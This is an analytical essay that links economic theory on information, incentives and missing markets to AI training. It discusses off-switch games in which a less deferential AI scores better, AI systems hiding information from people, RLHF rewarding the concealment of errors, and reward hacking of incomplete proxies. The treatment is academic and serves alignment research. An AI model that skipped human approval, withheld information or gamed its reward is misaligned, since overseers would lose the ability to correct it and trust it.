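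Gottardi and Rahi prove a general version for economies with one consumption good. Let J be the number of assets and H the number of households. If J is at least H − 1 and there are at least 2JH states, then in almost every such economy some small change in public information makes everyone worse off and another makes everyone better off. The theorem requires at least eight states for two households and two assets, and at least nine assets and 180 states for ten households. It doesn't identify the harmful changes, and Gottardi and Rahi say that nobody can without much stronger assumptions about the economy.

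A change in information can make everyone worse off in an economy with one good and two periods, whereas adding a new asset can't.

The losses come from how markets respond to the news. Gottardi and Rahi show that after any change in information, a planner with the same assets and the same information could almost always make everyone better off. In the first column of the table, a planner who knew shock A could still order the households to make their old trades, which share most of A, and add new ones that cover B. The loss would then be 0.9, half the loss without news. The households won't do this themselves, because once they know A, the one it favors won't pay the other.

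### Watching what an expert does

People who hire experts often can't use the farm owner's kind of contract. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studies an expert who cares only about seeming competent and whose client can't tie pay to results. He asks whether the client should observe what the expert does or only the results.

His numerical example can be told as a story about a consultant who advises a firm to expand or to wait. A boom and a slump are equally likely, and the right advice is to expand before a boom and wait before a slump. Half of the consultants are able and always recognise a coming boom, but before a slump their private evidence is no better than a coin toss. The other half's evidence is no better than a coin toss in either case, and no consultant knows which kind they are.

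If the firm learns only whether the advice worked, consultants do best by following their evidence, since a success improves their reputation. Able consultants are then right three-quarters of the time and the others half the time, so the advice is right 5/8 of the time on average.

Now suppose the firm sees the advice too. If consultants kept following their evidence, the firm would judge the chance that a consultant is able as follows.

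| Advice | A boom follows | A slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Wait | 0 | 1/2 |

Advising the firm to expand is better for a consultant's reputation if a boom follows and no worse if a slump does. Consultants whose evidence points to a slump therefore also say "expand". The advice is then right only half the time, and the firm can no longer use it to judge their ability. The firm would gain by promising not to look at the advice, but the promise has to be binding, because the firm will want to look once the consultant has spoken.

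In earlier models that Prat reviews, better information leads an agent to work less hard, for instance because someone whose talent is already well known has less to prove. Effort isn't a factor for Prat's consultant, who does harm by ignoring useful evidence. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* predicts something similar in committees whose discussions are public. Changing position between the debate and the vote would make a member look less able, so weaker members stick to their first opinion even after they come to think it is wrong.

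In Prat's model, observing the consequences never does harm. *Costly transparency* finds that this depends on mistakes in both directions being equally harmful. Suppose a flood expert puts the risk at 20%. Evacuating may be sensible, since staying through a flood is much worse than leaving needlessly. But an expert who expects the client to check the outcome has a reason to say "stay", because that will probably turn out to be right.

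### An AI with an off switch

The households, the consultant and the firm have partly conflicting aims. AI researchers have studied cases where a person and an AI share exactly the same payoff but know different things.

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the AI off. If the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows.

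In their File Deletion example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code for the job. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

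Suppose the AI always waits for approval. The person expects −1 from running the code on version 1.0 and refuses, but expects +2 on version 2.0 and approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and no other pair of policies does as well. A perfectly rational person is therefore better off in this example with an AI that sometimes doesn't ask.

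Garber and colleagues then prove that the best achievable payoff never falls when either side learns more, for the same reason as in Blackwell's theorem. Both sides could add noise to their new observations and follow their old policies, and since they share a payoff, neither has a reason to exploit the new information against the other. The proof lets the two sides share a coin toss unrelated to the facts, but they must otherwise add their noise separately, because noise added jointly could pass one side's knowledge to the other.

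The same guarantee doesn't cover how often the AI defers. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to wait every time, which yields a payoff of 1, compared with 5/6 for running code A without asking. If the person sees the full number, waiting every time yields 7/6 and running code A without asking yields 4/3. Better information raises the payoff under both plans and makes the less deferential plan the better one.

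More expressive communication has the same mixed effect. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the two sides a wider range of messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but they also construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message makes it switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Less deference isn't necessarily harmful, since it maximizes the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues are concerned about it because a payoff function may leave out some of what the person wants. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

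### A person who misreads the question

Giving the person better information can lower the payoff itself if they overlook what the AI's waiting reveals. Garber and colleagues prove this, and also show that giving the AI more information remains safe in that case. In a small example with new numbers, the AI again knows the type of code, and the six combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
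|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +5 | −3 |
| Version 1.1 | 0 | −3 |
| Version 2.0 | 0 | +4 |

The AI does best to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. A person who sees just the first digit of the version number approves on 2.0 but refuses on both 1.x versions, because running code has a negative average payoff across those two. The overall payoff is (5 + 4)/6, or 1.5. A person who sees the full number also approves on version 1.0, because running code there is worth +1 on average. But the AI asks only when the code is modern, so approving on version 1.0 loses 3, and the overall payoff falls to 1. A person who understood why the AI was asking would refuse on version 1.0, and the overall payoff would stay at 1.5.

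### When an AI should hide something

If people can misuse information, a helpful AI may have reason to withhold some of it. Earlier work showed that RLHF with raters who see only part of an AI's behaviour can reward the AI for hiding errors. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the AI fully shares the person's goals, and still find three reasons for it to hide information.

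One reason for an AI to hide information from a person is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person is choosing which version of a piece of software to install. The AI knows which versions will work on the machine but can't send a message, so it removes the others from the list. A shorter list normally carries less information, but a person who knows how the AI chose what to remove learns more from this one than from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan in which the AI doesn't reduce the person's information, if that information includes what the person can infer from knowing the AI's whole policy. If the AI can send messages freely, it also has no need to shorten the list.

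The AI may also disguise the options so that the person's choice reveals something about their preferences that is useful for later decisions. It has no such reason to disguise them if the person can tell it what they prefer.

The last reason is human error. In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, and a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. At the error rate they use for illustration, the summary yields about 3.93 on average and the manual about 3.86. The difference is small, and it depends on that model of error, which the paper doesn't test on people.

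They also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an AI that could hide some of them. When the AI had no private knowledge, each product it hid lowered the payoff. When it had private knowledge about two of the products and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which left the person no choice. With a more rational person, hiding that many made too little use of what the person knew.

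### Limiting what an AI can learn

When an AI may not share its designer's goals, whatever helps it do good may also help it do harm. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who lets an AI choose which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who is harmed is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer decides what share of patients to treat and how informative the AI's data may be.

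In the example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients. The designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and the data suit its purposes, and 3/8 on the best case.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted data, treat 4/9 of patients | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted data, treat 1/6 of patients | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

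The restriction lets the data identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any group in which fewer than a third would. Even a hostile AI that picks the patients least likely to benefit will then help a third of them. The designer does better than with unrestricted data, and better than without the AI.

Fudenberg and Liang show that this pattern is general. If a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should never limit how clearly the data identify people who would benefit, but may want to limit how clearly they identify people it would harm. If the treatment is likely to help, the two groups switch roles. Limiting only the number of patients treated is less effective, because with unrestricted data every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

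The conclusion comes from a highly simplified model in which the AI is either fully aligned with the designer or completely opposed, and makes its decisions only once, so the designer can't learn from experience. It also depends on how much the designer fears the worst case. A designer who cared only about the best case would give the AI all the data.

### What harm requires

Blackwell's argument covers any group that shares one payoff and follows the best joint plan. Better information can therefore lower the total payoff only if people's interests conflict or someone uses the signal badly. Conflicting interests alone aren't enough. The farm owner and the worker disagree about effort, but the weather record helps because the owner can commit to a contract. By contrast, the two households had not signed an insurance contract before the forecast, and the firm had not made a binding promise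 not to look at the consultant's advice. Even where the total payoff can't fall, people can lose something the payoff leaves out, as they might when an AI defers less.

The developer of the savings-advice assistant used an accurate signal poorly. The developer faced no rival and was free to give the signal a better weight.

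## What happens when some qualities are rewarded and others are not?

A developer can choose any weight for the signals they have, but can't weight a quality that no channel measures. Economists who studied the same problem in employment contracts in the early 1990s found that an employer should often reward the measurable part of a job at less than it is worth, and sometimes not at all.

### Paying teachers by test scores

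*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Reformers supported the idea. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill whatever the tests covered, and that a fixed salary was better. Standard economic models couldn't explain the opponents' position, because they gave each worker a single task and usually assumed that nobody works without a reward.

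Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher has two tasks, basic skills and higher-order thinking, and does some of each for a flat salary. Tests measure only the basic skills. This creates the *multitask problem*: when an employer can reward only some tasks, effort shifts towards those and away from the rest. The best bonus for each unit of measured basic skills is

α = (B₁ − d · B₂) / (1 + r · σ² · k)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. d is the effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The denominator reflects the cost of making the teacher's income depend on luck. It grows with the teacher's dislike of risk (r), the noise in the test scores (σ²), and the increase in the bonus needed to get one more unit of effort (k).

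Suppose the tests are perfectly accurate, so that the denominator is 1, and effort on basic skills is worth 10.

| Value of effort on thinking (B₂) | Thinking effort given up (d) | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.25 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | −2 |

The bonus equals the true value of basic skills only if the two tasks don't compete. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, d is negative and the school should pay more than basic skills are worth. In the last row, the school would do best to penalise good test scores even though it wants them. But teachers could easily exploit a penalty by lowering their pupils' scores, which takes no effort, so the sensible bonus is zero. None of these results depends on noise or dislike of risk.

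In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. A careless job is worthless however quickly it is finished. Suppose the builder will happily work eight hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to spend them, and the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get a job worth 16. With even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder spends all eight hours on speed and the job is worth 0. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

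The sudden collapse depends on the builder being perfectly indifferent between tasks, which few people are. The paper's evidence for the general pattern is suggestive. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. They argue that the franchisee, as owner, already has a reason to look after the business's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A manager with a large sales bonus would have a reason to neglect it.

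Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theory of the second best. An employer can usually encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Nobody can measure the teacher's work on higher-order thinking, so the school can encourage it only by reducing the rewards for competing tasks.

### A measure that is right only on average

George Baker reached a related conclusion in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the worker knows more than the employer about the situation in which each action takes place, and the performance measure values some situations wrongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks, one for each situation.

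An invented example shows the effect. A salesperson serves one bargain hunter and one regular customer. Each unit of effort on the bargain hunter adds 3 to recorded sales and 1 to long-run profit. Each unit on the regular, who will come back, adds 1 to recorded sales and 3 to long-run profit. Averaged over the two customers, a unit of effort adds 2 to each, so recorded sales measure profit correctly on average. Effort e on either customer costs the salesperson e²/2.

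| Commission on recorded sales | Effort on bargain hunter | Effort on regular | Profit minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.6 | **1.8** |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 120% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

If the shop could base the commission on profit itself, the best rate would be 100 per cent, which would yield 5. With the faulty measure, the best rate is 60 per cent, because a higher commission mostly produces more misdirected effort.

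This salesperson does nothing without a commission, so a weak incentive is better than none. The builder does good work without a bonus, so it is best not to offer one.

### Dividing a fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang carried the multitask problem over to AI in 2026. In their model, an assistant's answers have N qualities and the feedback channels cover K of them. The assistant divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among all N, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. How the assistant divides the budget depends on an *effective weight* for each quality:

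a = λ · r + (1 − λ) · w, if a channel covers the quality

a = (1 − λ) · w, if no channel does

Here w is the true worth of the quality and r is the reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives the assistant's behaviour, rather than what the assistant already pursues. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

When feedback channels cover some qualities and miss others, the assistant provably never puts too much effort into the missed ones and generally puts in too little. The total value then falls short of the best possible. This theorem compares an incomplete set of channels with the ideal outcome. It doesn't cover the choice developers usually face, between one incomplete set and a slightly larger one.

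The following calculation uses Wang and Huang's model to make the comparison, but it is not in their paper. Suppose accuracy, pleasantness and long-term benefit each have a true worth of 1. The amount of each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 1. Before any reward, the assistant gives each quality a weight of 0.5. Rewarding a quality raises its weight to 1. The assistant then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

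| Qualities covered | Weights | Shares of effort | Value | Value if uncovered qualities have no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | **1.732** | – |
| Accuracy | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 1.633 | 1 |
| Accuracy and pleasantness | 1, 1, 0.5 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 1.667 | 1.414 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | **1.732** | **1.732** |

The first channel lowers the value by about 6 per cent, although it measures accuracy perfectly and rewards it at its true worth. The second channel recovers about a third of the loss, so an assistant with two channels is still worse than one with none. The third channel recovers the rest.

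In the last column, where the assistant ignores every quality that has no reward, each new channel helps. As long as the developer rewards each covered quality at its true worth, a new channel does harm only where something was already sustaining the unmeasured qualities. Otherwise there is nothing for it to displace. (A developer who greatly overpays for a new quality can do harm in either case, by drawing effort away from the other measured ones.)

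An unmeasured quality can persist even if no goal of the assistant's own sustains it. In the earlier savings example, training gave no weight to long-term benefit, yet the blunt answer scored 8 on it. Accurate advice about a weak business plan happened to be good for the user, so the accuracy channel sustained long-term benefit as a by-product until the pleasantness channel made flattery earn more reward. Wang and Huang mention that such by-products soften the multitask problem. They do, but adding a new channel can eliminate them.

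### Does covering more qualities always help?

Wang and Huang hold that a developer can improve outcomes by covering more qualities, at least while the AI isn't capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself. The first channel in the table is a counterexample, and when there are more qualities, adding channels after the first can also do harm. With ten qualities and the same weights, the value starts at 3.162 and changes as follows.

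| Qualities covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3.162 | 3.051 | 3.000 | 2.982 | 2.985 | 3.053 | 3.162 |

A developer who has one channel and keeps adding others would need seven before the assistant did better than it had with one.

The same numbers weaken another of Wang and Huang's conclusions, that reward hacking gets worse without limit as AI systems gain tools. They argue that every pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while developers' capacity to check them grows more slowly. Under these assumptions, the share of qualities that channels cover falls towards zero. But their conclusion also requires distortion to keep rising as the share falls, and in the ten-quality example the value improves as coverage drops from three qualities to zero.

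These losses are modest, at 6 per cent or less. With a background weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, adding the first of ten channels would cut the value by 42 per cent, from 3.162 to 1.820. This loss is larger partly because the budget is fixed. An assistant with a weight of 0.1 on everything behaves the same as one with a weight of 1 on everything, because both spend the whole budget. If a reward also increased total effort, as it does with the salesperson, a first channel would do less harm and might do good.

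### A condition for more weight to help

The calculation leads to a general rule. An assistant that maximises the sum of aᵢ√eᵢ with a budget of 1 spends aᵢ²/Σa² on quality i, where Σa² is the sum of all the squared weights. The true value of the result is

V = Σ wᵢaᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ²)

Differentiating V with respect to one weight, aⱼ, shows that a small increase in it helps only if

aⱼ / wⱼ < Σ aᵢ² / Σ wᵢaᵢ

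The left side is the ratio of quality j's effective weight to its true worth. The right side is the average of this ratio over all the qualities, with each counted in proportion to wᵢaᵢ. Adding weight to a quality therefore helps if the quality is underweighted compared with the average and does harm if it is overweighted. For curves other than the square root, the average takes a different form, but the condition still compares one quality's ratio with an average.

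In the three-quality example, every ratio is 0.5 before any channel exists, so the average is also 0.5. No quality is underweighted, so no reward for a single quality can help. Rewarding accuracy raises its ratio to 1 and the average to 0.75, while the other two ratios stay at 0.5. The developer can then improve the outcome by raising the weight on pleasantness or long-term benefit, or by reducing the reward for accuracy.

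Wang and Huang call the left-hand ratio the *distortion index*, and they go furthest beyond the economics of 1991 by showing that it can be estimated before release. An employer can't look inside a worker, but a developer can calculate how a reward model's score responds to each quality, estimate the true worths from user studies, and predict which qualities will get too much effort. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and an index below 1 to mean too little. But with a fixed budget, the effort a quality gets also depends on the other qualities' ratios. When only accuracy is rewarded, it gets ⅔ of the effort, twice the ideal share, even though its index is exactly 1.

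The condition applies to small changes, and a large one can overshoot. In the ten-quality example with one channel, the average ratio is 0.59 and the uncovered qualities are at 0.5, so covering a second quality should help. If the reward raises that quality's weight to 0.6, the value rises from 3.051 to 3.055, but if it raises the weight to 1, the value falls to 3.000.

Using the condition also requires estimating how strongly the assistant already pursues unmeasured qualities. Some ways of designing channels depend less on this estimate than others.

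### The cleaning robot again

Suppose the owner in Skalse and colleagues' 2022 cleaning-robot example values all three rooms equally, at [1, 1, 1], and adds rewards one room at a time. Each proxy below lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0] | No | All behaviours score the same, so none can rank wrongly above another |
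| [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Cleaning the attic scores above cleaning both other rooms |
| [1, 1, 0] | No | Only the kitchen is unrewarded, and it can at most cancel out one rewarded room |

As in the table of three qualities, rewarding the first one creates the problem, and rewarding another reduces it. With ten equal rooms, any proxy that rewards between one and eight of them is hackable, because cleaning one rewarded room then scores higher than cleaning two or more unrewarded ones. A proxy that rewards nothing is unhackable only because it gives the robot no guidance, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily a good one.

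Even the two-room reward is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose it can also decide by coin toss. Cleaning the attic half the time then scores 0.5 on the proxy and cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0, although they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an AI can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and ones that rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. Considering only behaviours that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

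A hackable proxy need not be hacked, because the definition requires only that a badly ranked pair exists somewhere. If a robot that has cleaned nothing starts to earn the attic reward, the house improves from 0 to 1. The owner loses only if the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to clean the attic. Whether this happens depends on where training starts, whether the rooms compete for the robot's time, and how hard training optimises. Skalse and colleagues add that many badly ranked pairs are irrelevant in practice, since an AI learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, also from 2022, in which training on deliberately faulty proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

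### Optimising an incomplete proxy to the limit

In a 2020 paper on incomplete proxies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. In their model, the person always prefers more of each attribute, resources limit which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum level.

If the process settles, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

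In their example, an online platform has four goals: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The platform's ranking algorithm optimises only ad revenue and engagement. The figures below show one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for every attribute.

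| Ad revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the algorithm uses spare resources and everyone gains. After the second row, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from the attributes it ignores, and the trade-off gets steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same rise and fall in their own version.

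Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, however low, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach at least this level must be *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch endlessly in any direction. Second, some ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness unlimited harm is not guaranteed.

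Each attribute added to the proxy in the platform example improves the final outcome, so the theorem should not be read as an argument against adding channels. A proxy that covers one attribute ends with a utility of 10, two attributes give 14.1, three give 17.3, and all four give 20. Every incomplete proxy still ends below the starting value of 18. The last column of the three-quality table shows the same pattern for the same reason. Optimisation to the limit leaves the ignored attributes with no support, so a new channel has none to displace. A new channel does its harm earlier, while the ignored attributes still have some support.

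### What the 2026 papers change

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it doesn't guarantee harm. The lowest possible levels of the qualities may be high enough to prevent it. In Neth's example, a person values happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and neither can drop below zero. Optimising happiness always ends at a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a gain for someone who started with 2 of each, although compactness holds in both cases.

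The condition is also too strict, because it fails for any utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, some ignored attribute is above its lowest level. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some ignored attribute is above its lowest level today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then ends in a state worse than today's. On the platform, the best possible utility without any diversity is 17.3. If the platform starts at a utility of 18, Actual Balance holds, and optimising any proxy that ignores diversity eventually does net harm. If it starts at 16, the condition fails, and optimising a proxy for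 the other three attributes would leave the platform better off.

Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness, because it depends on whether people would accept losing all of some neglected quality in return for the best possible levels of the others. Like the older theorem, it applies only to the end point of optimisation. Neth acknowledges that the results give no information about how quickly the harm arrives, and training may stop before it does.

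In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a proxy that increases with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that for any state in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, optimising some proxy of this kind leads towards that state, even if people would hate it. Their example is a restaurant run by an AI whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but which ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers with no satisfaction at all.

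On the platform, a proxy that covers all four attributes but weights ad revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others ends at a utility of 12.8, lower than the 14.1 from covering just two attributes at equal weights. Bad weights can therefore reduce utility more than missing channels do. Cross and colleagues prove only that such harmful proxies exist, and they say they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. Optimisation in their model also wastes nothing, so it at least reaches an outcome where no attribute could improve without another getting worse.

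The most pessimistic of these papers concerns how much developers would have to communicate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an extremely capable AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They prove a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about what people really want if the result is to be safe on average:

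bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which the AI could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between a safe result and what the AI would achieve by optimising an objective unrelated to human wishes. The bound grows as p shrinks because a designer who can't predict which outcomes will be achievable has to specify many acceptable alternatives.

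Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but the figure depends heavily on the inputs. If a safe result scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, an unrelated objective would give about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The true requirement may be much higher than the bound, and nobody has measured the inputs. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the AI generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

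Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best the AI could do with no information. The platform's algorithm shows why, since it raised the proxy and true utility together at first. The theorem establishes that a good stopping point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

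## How well does the economics fit the training of an AI?

The comparison between economics and AI training began with contracts. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the reward function a designer gives an AI with the contract an employer gives a worker. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance, and it would align the worker perfectly with the employer. Real contracts have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons for those gaps with the reasons for faulty rewards. Some employers leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, much as some designers expect to revise the reward.

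The same paper describes complete, competitive markets as a form of alignment. Such markets lead self-interested traders to an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with more weight on people who owned more at the start. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield didn't treat each feedback channel as a market. Applying the theorems on missing markets requires that extra step, which depends on the following matches.

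| Economics | AI training | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Feedback channel | Nobody buys or sells anything through a channel |
| Price | Reward weight | Supply and demand move a price, but a developer sets a weight |
| Trader | Model being trained | There is usually one model, and it owns nothing |
| Planner | Developer | A developer controls far more than any government does |
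| Welfare | True objective | "Everyone is worse off" has no meaning when there is a single objective |

How much these weak points matter depends on which piece of economics someone wants to use.

### Weights that the developer can't change

The theorem of the second best doesn't depend on markets, so it can apply to a training run if the developer can't change some of the effective weights.

The calculation below uses Wang and Huang's model, with the same three equally valuable qualities as before, but it isn't in their paper. Suppose pleasantness is stuck at an effective weight of 1.5 because old rating data over-reward it, and long-term benefit is stuck at 0.5 because no channel measures it. The developer can choose only the weight on accuracy, a. The value of the result is then

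V = (2 + a) / √(2.5 + a²)

which is highest when a is 1.25, although accuracy is worth 1. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show what happens with different stuck weights.

| Stuck weights | Best weight on accuracy | Value at the best weight | Value if accuracy gets its true worth of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | **1.612** | 1.604 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.83 | **1.673** | 1.667 |
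| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.732** | 1.633 |

The first row is a literal case of the theorem. The stuck weights make the model put nine times as much effort into pleasantness as into long-term benefit. This is the broken condition F₁/Fₙ = k · G₁/Gₙ, with k = ⅓. The developer's best response is to break the remaining rule as well, but the gain is only about half a per cent, and the developer can't find the right weight without knowing both stuck weights.

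A single stuck weight does no harm in this model, because total effort is fixed and only the ratios between weights affect how it is divided. If only pleasantness were stuck at 1.5, the developer could raise the other two weights to 1.5 and get the best possible value, 1.732. The last row works for the same reason. The theorem matters when the weights on at least two qualities are stuck in the wrong proportion to each other.

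Some limits of this kind may come from the model and the designer's vocabulary. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a designer who steers a language model through the reward implied by a prompt. The designer can describe only coarse features of the output, and the model may be unable to improve one feature without spoiling another. As a result, there are outputs the model could produce that the designer cannot get with any reward function they can write. In the paper's example, a designer wants a reading list with a certain balance of narrow topics but can ask only for broad ones. Giving several copies of the model different instructions and merging their lists can sometimes produce the balance that no single copy would. The result concerns prompts, so it supports the idea of stuck weights in training only by analogy.

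### Channels without prices

The theorems on incomplete markets fit much less well. When a new market hurts everyone, it does so by changing the prices of other things that people trade. Price changes can't hurt a household that has nobody to trade with. A lone model in training is in a similar position. The developer sets its reward weights, and the model's behavior doesn't change them.

The marginal value of effort inside the model is the closest equivalent to a market price. In the three-quality example, the first channel, which rewards only accuracy, raises this value by 41 per cent, and each unrewarded quality loses half its effort. The increase resembles a new market raising the price of a scarce input, but it does damage only because the weights are wrong. If the effective weights were proportional to true worth, the model would reach the best outcome however valuable effort became.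 Ann and Ben, by contrast, each knew exactly what firewood, ice and food were worth to them, and both still lost when the spring market opened.

For a single model, "opening a market can hurt everyone" is only a metaphor for what a new feedback channel can do. It would be a mistake to apply Cass and Citanna's condition to the number of missing channels. The case for expecting harm has to rest on the theory of the second best and the multitask problem.

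### The closest match

Wang and Huang call training "a precise instance" of the multitask problem, and the mathematics supports them. In both settings, effort is limited, there are more qualities than measures of them, and behaviour responds to the measures. Unlike an employee, a language model doesn't have to be paid for bearing risk, so the denominator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes 1. The numerator still includes a deduction for the unmeasured work that the reward displaces.

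Whether a real language model behaves like this is an empirical question. Wang and Huang use an "as if" defence common in economics: the model needn't actually divide a budget among weighted qualities, as long as it behaves as if it did. They suggest testing this with a method from consumer theory, by varying the model's token budget and the cost of each quality and checking whether its choices ever contradict each other. A model would fail if it picked mix A when mix B was also within budget, and later picked B when A cost less. Wang and Huang leave controlled experiments on their predictions to future work.

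They are less convincing about what counts as a channel. A critic might object that one overall score can cover every quality at once. They answer that a single score gives the model only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator that produces it. But a model that maximised a score equal to the true objective would do perfectly, even though that score would cover only one quality by their count. Their own formulas also depend on how the score responds to each quality, and one score can respond to many.

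Employers can get round the multitask problem by selling the firm to the worker, who then bears all the consequences of neglecting something. This approach might carry over to AI too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see an equivalent in rewarding an AI for broad results as well as its own task. The reward for a system that tags photographs for a social network might also depend on the network's size, revenue and bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably make all three worse, so it would lower the reward even if nobody had thought to penalise offensive tags. This is a reason to add feedback channels, provided the new ones respond to what the old ones missed.

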